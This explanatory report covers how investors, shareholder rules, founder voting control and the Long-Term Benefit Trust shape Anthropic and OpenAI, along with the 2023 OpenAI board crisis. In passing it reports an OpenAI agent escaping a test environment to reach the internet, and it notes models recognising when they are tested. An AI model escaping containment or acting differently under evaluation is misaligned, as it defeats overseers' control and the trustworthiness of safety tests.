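Berk and van Binsbergen are more hopeful about new investment. An investor who pays for work that no profit-seeker would fund, such as safety research with no commercial use, makes that work possible, but one who declines to join a popular funding round is mostly replaced by another investor.

New money also gives investors a chance to set terms. SoftBank used its investment to press for a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into non-voting shares. Amazon has also agreed to a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity on schedule. Anthropic can therefore borrow more as its computing grows, which gives it an incentive to expand.

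Investors' demands were clearest when a safety-oriented choice threatened sales. In March 2026, some of Anthropic's investors tried to calm its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, seven people familiar with the matter told Reuters (CNA, *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say*). Amodei had spoken to major backers, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other investors were calling their contacts in the Trump administration. Investors feared that the government would ban Anthropic's models at every company that works for the Pentagon. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

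Anthropic's large backers kept quiet in public. Jassy declined to take the company's side when it came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Hegseth, according to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Their silence is weak evidence of disapproval, though, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked its backers to say nothing.

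The investors wanted a settlement, a less specific demand than dropping the limits, but Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms. Some investors told CNA's sources that they couldn't press harder because Amodei would alienate employees, and the consumers who had flocked to Anthropic because of his stand, if he gave in. Pressure from employees and customers was offsetting some of the pressure from investors.

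Anthropic could still raise money after refusing. By early June it had closed a $65 billion funding round at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), compared with $380 billion in February. Its annualised revenue had grown from about $19 billion in early March to $47 billion, which is enough to explain the valuation, though investors may also have admired its stand.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, kept its access to capital through a scandal of a different kind. In January 2026, while users of its chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real women and children, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, well above its $15 billion target. This shows little about what the investors thought of the scandal, because they had probably agreed to most of the terms before it broke.

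### Going public or waiting

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. By the autumn, OpenAI had postponed its share sale until at least 2027, while Anthropic had chosen not to delay. Altman gave safety as the reason for OpenAI's delay and added, "we don't feel pressure on that" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

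Private investors spared OpenAI the pressure to go public. It lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace, so it can't go without outside money for long. But it had raised $122 billion in March, enough to cover losses of that size for about three years. A company with less generous backers might have had to go public regardless of its chief executive's views on safety. The investors' money had this effect whether or not they cared about safety, and waiting suits them because they can own a growing company before the public can.

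Waiting also let OpenAI avoid publishing a prospectus. Anyone can now read what Anthropic told investors about its models, its costs and its ability to control what it builds, but nobody outside OpenAI and its advisers can read the same information about OpenAI.

Anthropic went ahead with its Nasdaq listing on 19 November, while OpenAI had no public shareholders, but the two companies' releases that autumn don't clearly show that OpenAI was more careful. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. OpenAI released a model on the same day as Opus 5.5. It also held back another, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training of its most capable models after one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and reached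 the internet. The escape explains that pause much better than the lack of public shareholders does.

### What the price of Anthropic's shares shows

Demand for Anthropic's shares was heavy after the company issued a prospectus with 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 but sold about 980 million at $83, according to The Tech Portal. The shares opened 34% higher at $111.50, then slipped to around $99.

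We can't tell from Anthropic's share price whether buyers consider a catastrophe unlikely, because extinction would make every investment equally worthless, which is the idea behind thezvi's joke about shares and bonds. If p is the chance of extinction, and S and B are what Anthropic's shares and some other investment will be worth otherwise, the buyer compares (1 − p)S with (1 − p)B, and the factor 1 − p cancels. Buyers who agree on S and B will therefore pay the same price whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or zero.

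The risk of a smaller disaster, one that ruins the company but leaves its investors alive, should lower the share price. Suppose a buyer sees a 10% chance of this. Ignoring interest, a share bought at $99 must then be worth $110 if the company survives, because 0.9 × 110 = 99, a difference of 11%. Analysts' valuations differed by 68%, from $92 a share at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. With a spread that wide, nobody could tell from the share price whether investors had allowed for a 10% chance of ruin.

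Many of the buyers weren't judging the risks. Funds that track a stock index have to buy shares in any company added to it, and the analytics firm Intropic estimated that these funds would take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. The Korea Times also quoted an analyst at the research firm IPOX who thought some investors simply didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

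Lenders may have more reason than shareholders to worry, because they gain nothing extra if the company does brilliantly and can lose everything if it fails. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt (which gets repaid after other debts) was yielding about 8.5%, according to thezvi, who thought this fair compared with other companies' bonds. If that is right, lenders were treating Anthropic as an ordinary, somewhat risky borrower. Professional analysts have also concentrated on ordinary risks. In June, PitchBook singled out Anthropic's dependence on a few computing suppliers as the risk that investors were pricing in.

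Insurance would put a price on the risks of AI if insurers were willing to cover them. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If such an incident were uninsured, shareholders would lose at most the value of their shares, and victims would bear the rest of the loss.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

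An investor who wanted to reward careful companies would need to know what each one spends on safety. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that its returns were unclear and that it competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, but the draft gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times.

Anthropic was franker about the limits of that work, admitting that its models may notice when it is testing them, which makes the results less reliable. It also warned that AI-assisted research might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". These passages are mostly about the business, since a prospectus tells investors how they could lose money. It describes a serious accident at any AI company as a cause of reputational damage and new regulation. The *Los Angeles Times* commentary *Anthropic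 says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic also declined to assure investors that it would achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity.

Observers disagree about whether Anthropic used safety to sell its shares. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that AI companies' calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the companies went public. Presenting themselves as the safest bet could also help the largest companies shut out smaller rivals. Thezvi read the prospectus and concluded nearly the opposite, that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both could be right, because a general reputation for care may attract investors while a promise to give up profits probably wouldn't. If Anthropic had expected investors to pay more for real sacrifices, it would have had good reason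 to describe them in detail.

The best figure for safety spending comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September. It proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% in research that AI itself carried out.

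Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explained that computing is also an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips. On the other hand, Anthropic chose the week, and the total leaves out the computing that serves customers. The figure is close to the 5% starting value in Gan's model of the AI race. One week is too short to show a trend, but Anthropic says it will keep publishing these measurements, so outsiders should be able to see whether the share falls now that the company has public shareholders.

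### Bills that have to be paid

Nearly all of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments are for computing. Besides its deals with Amazon and SpaceX, it has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $31 billion with Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from the smaller cloud providers Nscale and Lambda, according to thezvi. The company can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. Hindustan Times reported that the SpaceX agreement alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all its computing capacity is running, which Anthropic expected by December 2026.

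These bills give Anthropic a reason to keep releasing models. Its customers pay by usage, and they use more when there is a new model. Anthropic told investors that staying at the frontier means releasing models with little or no gap between them, Hindustan Times reported. Holding a model back for safety reasons would reduce its income but not its computing bills. Anthropic also warned that slower growth than it expects could strain its finances and raise the risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit.

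This pressure is weaker in the short run than the total suggests. Anthropic's cash at the end of September and the money it raised in November, before fees, come to about $239 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion it owes within twelve months. The company could afford to delay a model for several months, so its bills would not justify releasing one it considered dangerous.

A long slowdown would be harder to afford. The commitments due before the end of 2030 total roughly $450 billion. After the first year's $70 billion, Anthropic would owe $380 billion over three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. Its annualised revenue in October was $81 billion, so revenue would have to grow by more than 40% to cover these contracts, before paying any staff. That is a modest target for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter. But if pacing (deliberately slowing the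 growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up) held revenue at its October level, Anthropic would fall at least $36 billion a year short and have to draw on its savings or renegotiate.

Anthropic's founders can outvote any shareholder who wants faster growth, but the company is still bound by its contracts with computing suppliers such as Google. In this respect the suppliers constrain Anthropic more than its shareholders do, though several suppliers are also shareholders. Because of these contracts, an industry-wide slowdown could hurt Anthropic financially, which is some evidence that its leaders are sincere when they call for one.

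### How share prices reacted to calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk quickly backed him. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on Monday Nvidia fell more than 3% and the main index of American chipmakers almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1% to 2%. In Tokyo, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by as much as 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*.

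Nobody can say how much of this the essay caused. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel that day, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had touched 5%. Mint's *US market crash* also cited that week's Federal Reserve meeting, at which investors expected the first rate rise in more than three years. Expensive oil and rising interest rates would normally hurt most technology shares, so they don't easily explain why chipmakers fell while some of their biggest customers rose. That split is the best evidence that fear of a slowdown played a part, though it was not stable, since Meta's shares had been falling in early trading.

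Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown could suit the cloud companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had, much as Amazon did when it stopped expanding its warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia doesn't have that option, because its income comes from other companies building data centres. An investor's attitude to pacing may therefore depend on what else it owns. Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and by Luria's reasoning they could benefit from a slowdown. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which bought Anthropic shares in November, probably wouldn't benefit.

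The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, lost more than $600 billion in value over two days and then recovered. Hindustan Times attributed the recovery to investors' enthusiasm for a new AI assistant from Meta and to Amodei and Altman stressing that pacing would not mean their companies invested less. There is no direct evidence that falling share prices prompted this reassurance, and they may have meant it from the start. Luria doubted that the companies were slowing down, since none of them had announced a halt to training.

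## How much say do shareholders have over AI companies?

Shareholders can vote on how a public company handles AI, but the results are rarely binding. Founders control about half the votes or more at Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns xAI), so outside shareholders are unlikely to outvote them. OpenAI has no public shareholders. The US government has proposed abolishing the rule that puts most of these questions on the ballot.

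### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 determines which proposals a company must print in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting. Most shareholders vote on the card that comes with this document, so a proposal that isn't in it gets few votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the first version of the rule in 1942, according to *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8* by Gensler (2022), who was SEC chair when he wrote it.

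A shareholder needs only $25,000 of shares held for one year, or $2,000 held for three, to use the rule. The company can print the proposal, usually with advice to vote against it, or try to exclude it on one of 13 grounds. For example, it can exclude a request that it has already carried out or one that would micromanage the business. In *Statement On Staff Legal Bulletin 14M*, SEC commissioner Crenshaw (2025) wrote that excluding a proposal "all but guarantees it will never make it to a shareholder vote".

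Directors can legally ignore most shareholder proposals even if they win, because campaigners word them as requests. A large vote still matters to directors, since the pension funds and index funds that supported the proposal also vote on whether the directors keep their seats. Some companies would rather negotiate than face a vote, though the concessions they make can be small. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, withdrew a proposal on renewable energy at Apple before the 2026 meeting because Apple agreed to improve some wording in its disclosures.

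### What shareholders have asked for

Apple's shareholders have voted on AI several times. In 2024 a proposal asking the board for a report on the company's use of AI won more than 36% of the votes, the most of any shareholder proposal at that meeting. In 2025 the most popular proposal asked for a report on whether Apple acquires and uses data for AI ethically. No AI proposal reached the ballot in 2026. Tulipshare, a British shareholder group, had submitted one asking how AI and data centres might affect Apple's long-term energy strategy, but Apple told the SEC that it was micromanagement.

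All three requests were for reports, so even if they had all succeeded, shareholders would have learned more about Apple's AI without changing it. Apple also isn't a frontier AI company. Grogan-Fenn notes that in January 2026 it announced a partnership to use technology from Google's Gemini models in its assistant, Siri. Apple's shareholders have no vote on how Google trains those models.

Shareholders have made similar requests of companies closer to the frontier. In December 2023 about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI five months later, but the vote doesn't explain that report, because Microsoft had promised the White House one before the vote. In 2024 shareholders at Alphabet and Meta rejected misinformation proposals much like the one at Microsoft, and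 Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for a board committee on AI.

### Why founder control matters

A proposal's vote share understates its support among outside shareholders if founders or other insiders hold many of the votes. Suppose that insiders hold a fraction i of the votes and all oppose a proposal that wins a fraction v of the total. The share of outside votes that it won is

v/(1 − i)

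If insiders hold 51% of the votes and a proposal gets 15%, outside support is 0.15/0.49, or about 31%. That is close to the support an AI proposal won in 2024 at Apple, which has no controlling shareholder. This calculation assumes that everyone votes. If a fifth of the outside votes go unused, a 15% result means that about 35% of the outside votes cast were in favour.

Founder control can also keep a proposal from returning. A company can leave out a proposal that shareholders have voted on recently if too few supported it, as EIN Presswire's *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2025) explains. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. Here is how much outside support a proposal needs to clear each minimum if all the insiders vote against it:

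| Insiders' share of votes | After one vote | After two votes | After three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 51% | 10% | 31% | 51% |
| 58% | 12% | 36% | 60% |

At a company where insiders hold 51%, campaigners therefore need support from a majority of outside shareholders to resubmit a proposal after its third vote. Campaigns often take several years to build support, so this rule ends many of them early at companies that founders control.

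Ignoring outside shareholders can be expensive. For years activists tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Listening to the activists might not have prevented the settlement, since a report on a problem doesn't fix it. But they had identified a real danger to the company and had no way to make its founder act on it.

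### The US rules are changing

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that they wouldn't recommend enforcement action. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering nearly all such requests for the 2026 annual meeting season, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Companies still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder, but they no longer needed the staff's agreement.

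Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals for 2026, 17% fewer than the 951 in 2025, probably because some saw less point in filing. Exclusions by companies don't explain the fall, since the count covers all submissions, and EIN Presswire found that companies didn't seem to exclude proposals at a much higher rate than before. A company that excluded a proposal without the staff's agreement risked a lawsuit, and a few were sued. About 7% of the proposals that reached a vote won a majority, compared with 14% in 2025. Nearly all the winners were about corporate governance, such as how shareholders elect directors.

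Large investors have also become more careful about talking to companies in private. In February 2025 the SEC's staff suggested that a big fund that presses managers too hard might have to file the longer disclosure form meant for investors who seek influence over a company, and many index funds then changed how they deal with companies. This may matter more than the lost proposals, because these funds own such large stakes in the big technology companies that a private request from one of them can have more influence than a small shareholder's proposal.

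The SEC went further on 16 September 2026 by proposing to rescind Rule 14a-8. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, and that state law and each company's governing documents should decide when shareholders can make proposals. Shareholders and companies have relied on the rule for more than 80 years, but the SEC says that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", according to The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026).

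Two related changes would weaken shareholders' remaining influence. A shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting, but the company could use the votes of everyone who had returned its proxy card to defeat it, except those who had ticked a box to prevent this. The SEC also wants to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, which investors file to tell other shareholders how they recommend voting, according to Newsfile (2026).

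Rule 14a-8 was still in force at the beginning of December 2026. The SEC had asked for public comments but had not adopted a final rule. If it does, Delaware, Texas and other states will have to decide what shareholders may propose, and investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom", according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Their fear is reasonable, because companies can choose where to incorporate and managers generally prefer fewer proposals.

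### Investors who want more AI

Some investors want companies to adopt AI faster. Activist hedge funds buy a stake in a company and campaign publicly for changes they think will raise its share price. They can also nominate their own candidates for the board, which shareholders elect in a binding vote. EIN Presswire's *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* describes three campaigns from early 2026. Starboard Value told the travel company TripAdvisor that its pace in adopting AI was unacceptable. Elliott Management wanted the London Stock Exchange Group to explain its AI plans better, because Elliott thought investors' fears of disruption were overstated. Irenic Capital Management told Snap, the owner of Snapchat, that AI "can and should replace many existing roles".

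A month after Irenic's letter, Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI, roughly as Irenic had asked. But Irenic couldn't have forced the decision, because Snap's two founders hold nearly all the votes and its publicly traded shares carry none. Managers may well have been planning the cuts already, and the letter probably gave them, at most, a good moment to announce them.

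These three companies mostly buy or apply AI. Pressure on them affects frontier AI companies indirectly, by adding to demand for their models, and has little to do with how carefully those companies train or release them.

Shareholders of the companies that build data centres are also asking whether the spending will pay off. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, has filed proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence*. It is asking each company to report the revenue that its AI products bring in and the revenue it would need to earn a competitive return. The effect on safety is uncertain, because poor figures might persuade a board either to build fewer data centres, which would slow AI development, or to release products sooner to improve the figures.

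SOC Investment Group also tried to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. In October it asked three of the banks selling the shares, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the sale, and in November it wrote to investors urging caution. The sale went ahead nine days later.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic gave public shareholders less power than most companies do. Its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of share:

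| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
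| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share keeps a majority of votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The seven together own about 10% of Anthropic, so four people with roughly 6% of the company can outvote everyone else. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but a founder who gave away 98% would still have a say over the Class F share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

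If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which lets ordinary shareholders decide. This is unlikely to happen soon, because the seven founders can't tie unless at least one of them abstains or leaves.

The founders' real voting power is greater than 50.1%, because they own Class A shares too. They hold a larger fraction of Class A than of the whole company, since Amazon's and Google's shares don't vote. If that fraction is 15%, the founders have

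50.1% + 0.15 × 49.9% ≈ 58%

of the votes. A proposal that every other shareholder supported would get 42% and lose. Campaigners will also have to wait before they can try. Someone who bought shares on the first day of trading can't file a proposal under the current rule until November 2027, by which time the rule may no longer exist.

Reports differ on when the founders' control would end. Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share lapses once their company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The Los Angeles Times reports that their control would end about three years after fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic. Both could be right if founders can stay members for a few years after they leave Anthropic.

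### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the company's founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their one Class T share elects four of the seven directors. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in those elections but decides who fills the other three seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, by Popular AI (2026), warns against adding the two powers together, because they apply to separate votes.

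The trust can't run the company from day to day or, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, directly dismiss Amodei as chief executive. But since a company's board appoints its chief executive, the trust can choose directors who would replace him, and remove its own directors if they refuse.

This power depends on the trustees filling their seats. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026). That left the trust with three of the six remaining directors, and Amodei could break a tie. During those months, the trust, which is meant to oversee the founders, couldn't have outvoted them on the board.

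The trustees also aren't mainly specialists in AI safety. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members could probably recognise a reckless business plan or a conflict of interest, but they would need help to judge whether a new model was safe enough to release, and much of that help would have to come from Anthropic's own staff.

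According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if they have employees' support. Employees vote on such special matters through their Class E shares, and how many votes they have depends almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to employees who have shown that they care about more than their own wealth. But they aren't indifferent to profit, as the trustees are meant to be, because a higher share price also means more money for their charities.

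Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation had no provision for overriding the trust, and loops guessed that any such mechanism was in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. For three years after the trust was created in 2023, outsiders had little way to check its independence.

### Is it better to keep shareholders out?

Anthropic's founders designed their control to withstand pressure from shareholders. Before the company listed, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the plan, who said the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The prospectus warns that the voting structure could prevent a merger that other shareholders want, so it could protect a cautious Anthropic from a buyer who planned to release models faster.

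However, the Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founder share in the first, which left control with the trust. Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's terms months earlier without this protection, against the wishes of some of its investors. Being private probably helped, since Anthropic could choose its investors and they couldn't easily sell. A listed company can't choose who buys its shares, so the founders had more reason to want a guaranteed majority in November than in March.

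There is some evidence that founder control is good for shareholders' returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the IPO scholar Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the most sought-after companies are best placed to demand unequal voting rights, which could explain the whole difference. The figures also don't measure safety.

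The argument against a guaranteed majority is that it protects reckless decisions as well as cautious ones. If Anthropic's founders decided to cut safety spending to catch a rival, shareholders who objected could only sell, complain or sue. Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh its public purpose against profit, and if the company is listed, shareholders with at least $2 million of its shares can sue to enforce that duty. But judges usually defer to directors who have no personal conflict of interest, and people who own no shares can't bring this kind of case even if the company's decisions endanger them.

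How much the public loses depends on what outside shareholders would have done with more power. So far they have mostly asked AI companies for reports, and none filed a proposal to delay a model at the companies above. The investors who pressed Anthropic hardest in 2026 wanted it to settle with the Pentagon. Judging by that record, giving shareholders control of Anthropic would probably have made it less cautious. The greater loss from founder control is in transparency, because a company that can't lose a shareholder vote has less reason to explain itself beforehand.

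The Los Angeles Times column discusses what would happen if the trustees came to believe that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use their board majority. The founders would defeat the trust if enough of Anthropic's employees sided with them, but their 50.1% wouldn't be enough without that support.

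## How did OpenAI's staff and investors overturn its board in 2023?

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the nonprofit board that controlled the company to reinstate its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Investors had lobbied for his return over the weekend and failed. Microsoft then offered to hire his team, and nearly all the staff threatened to join Microsoft. Two days later Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

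### A board that didn't answer to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, said at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the founders realised two years later they would need a very large computer (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped what they could earn. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in control.

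OpenAI's directors owed their loyalty to its mission, so they could make decisions that lost investors money. Most of them were independent and held no shares, according to OpenAI (2023). Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was bigger than 90% of public companies and not "terribly constraining", according to court records that GeekWire examined. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of the money from OpenAI's outside partners, which let it veto mergers and changes to the company's structure. In 2022 Altman told employees that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, and the company expanded its sales team. Microsoft put in another $10 billion the following January, for a total of $13 billion, but only the board could choose the chief executive.

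### Five days in November

At the request of fellow directors, Sutskever wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". On Friday 17 November he, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Their public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, phoned Microsoft with the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat. He resigned that night, as did the head of research and several others.

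On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. There was also talk of merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which at first reacted with "excitement", according to Sutskever's testimony in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

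By Sunday, investors were openly pressing for Altman's return (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*). The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people signed at first, along with Murati and Sutskever, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023). By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, and the three directors other than Sutskever were still holding out, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

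The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and accepted an investigation into his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### Why the staff's threat worked

Some investors spent Monday taking legal advice because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023). The threat of a lawsuit was weak because the directors had no duty to protect those investments, and a suit would have taken far longer than the few days in which OpenAI could have lost its staff. The venture capital firms were also in a worse position than Microsoft. Their shares might have become worthless if the staff moved to Microsoft, as Mathews (2023) pointed out in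 *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, while Microsoft would have had the people and a licence to the technology.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat believable. Suppose an employee is waiting to receive $2 million in shares and thinks OpenAI has a 50% chance of surviving without Altman. Staying is worth $1 million to her on average. If she resigned with no job to go to, she would lose the shares, so she would probably stay. But Microsoft's $25 billion was enough to match the shares that employees had not yet received. If she expects Microsoft to match hers, leaving is worth the full $2 million. Each new signature also made OpenAI less likely to survive, which gave everyone who hadn't signed another reason to sign.

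Microsoft had selfish reasons to be generous. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to join Microsoft's competitors.

The dismissal also threatened an almost complete sale of employees' shares. A group of investors led by Thrive Capital was about to buy them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. After Altman returned, the sale was going ahead again, and the group was to buy up to $1 billion of shares (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). That is about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees, though some of the sellers were former staff or investors. Employees could have signed the letter out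 of loyalty to Altman, but signing was also the best way to rescue the sale.

The directors could have responded by letting OpenAI collapse. In their letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the employees complained that the board had told managers this "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit that exists to make AI safe might reasonably prefer no OpenAI to a reckless one. But Microsoft was offering to employ the same people to do the same work, with no nonprofit board above them. Closing OpenAI would have moved the research out of the directors' control, so they had little to gain by holding out.

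### Did the market defeat a safety check?

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him and had described their reasons accurately. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, warned no key stakeholders and given Altman no chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

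This is good evidence that the directors weren't trying to stop a particular model, but weaker evidence that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. The new directors got their seats through the settlement, and they published only a summary of the review. In his own report, Sutskever had also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

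The old directors mainly complained that Altman kept them uninformed. This matters for safety because part-time directors can't judge a release they don't know about. Toner and McCauley testified that they first learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was used to the board not being well informed. Altman accepted that he probably hadn't emailed the board about the launch, but said directors had discussed building a chat product for months. He told the court in 2026 that there had been misunderstandings, but said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

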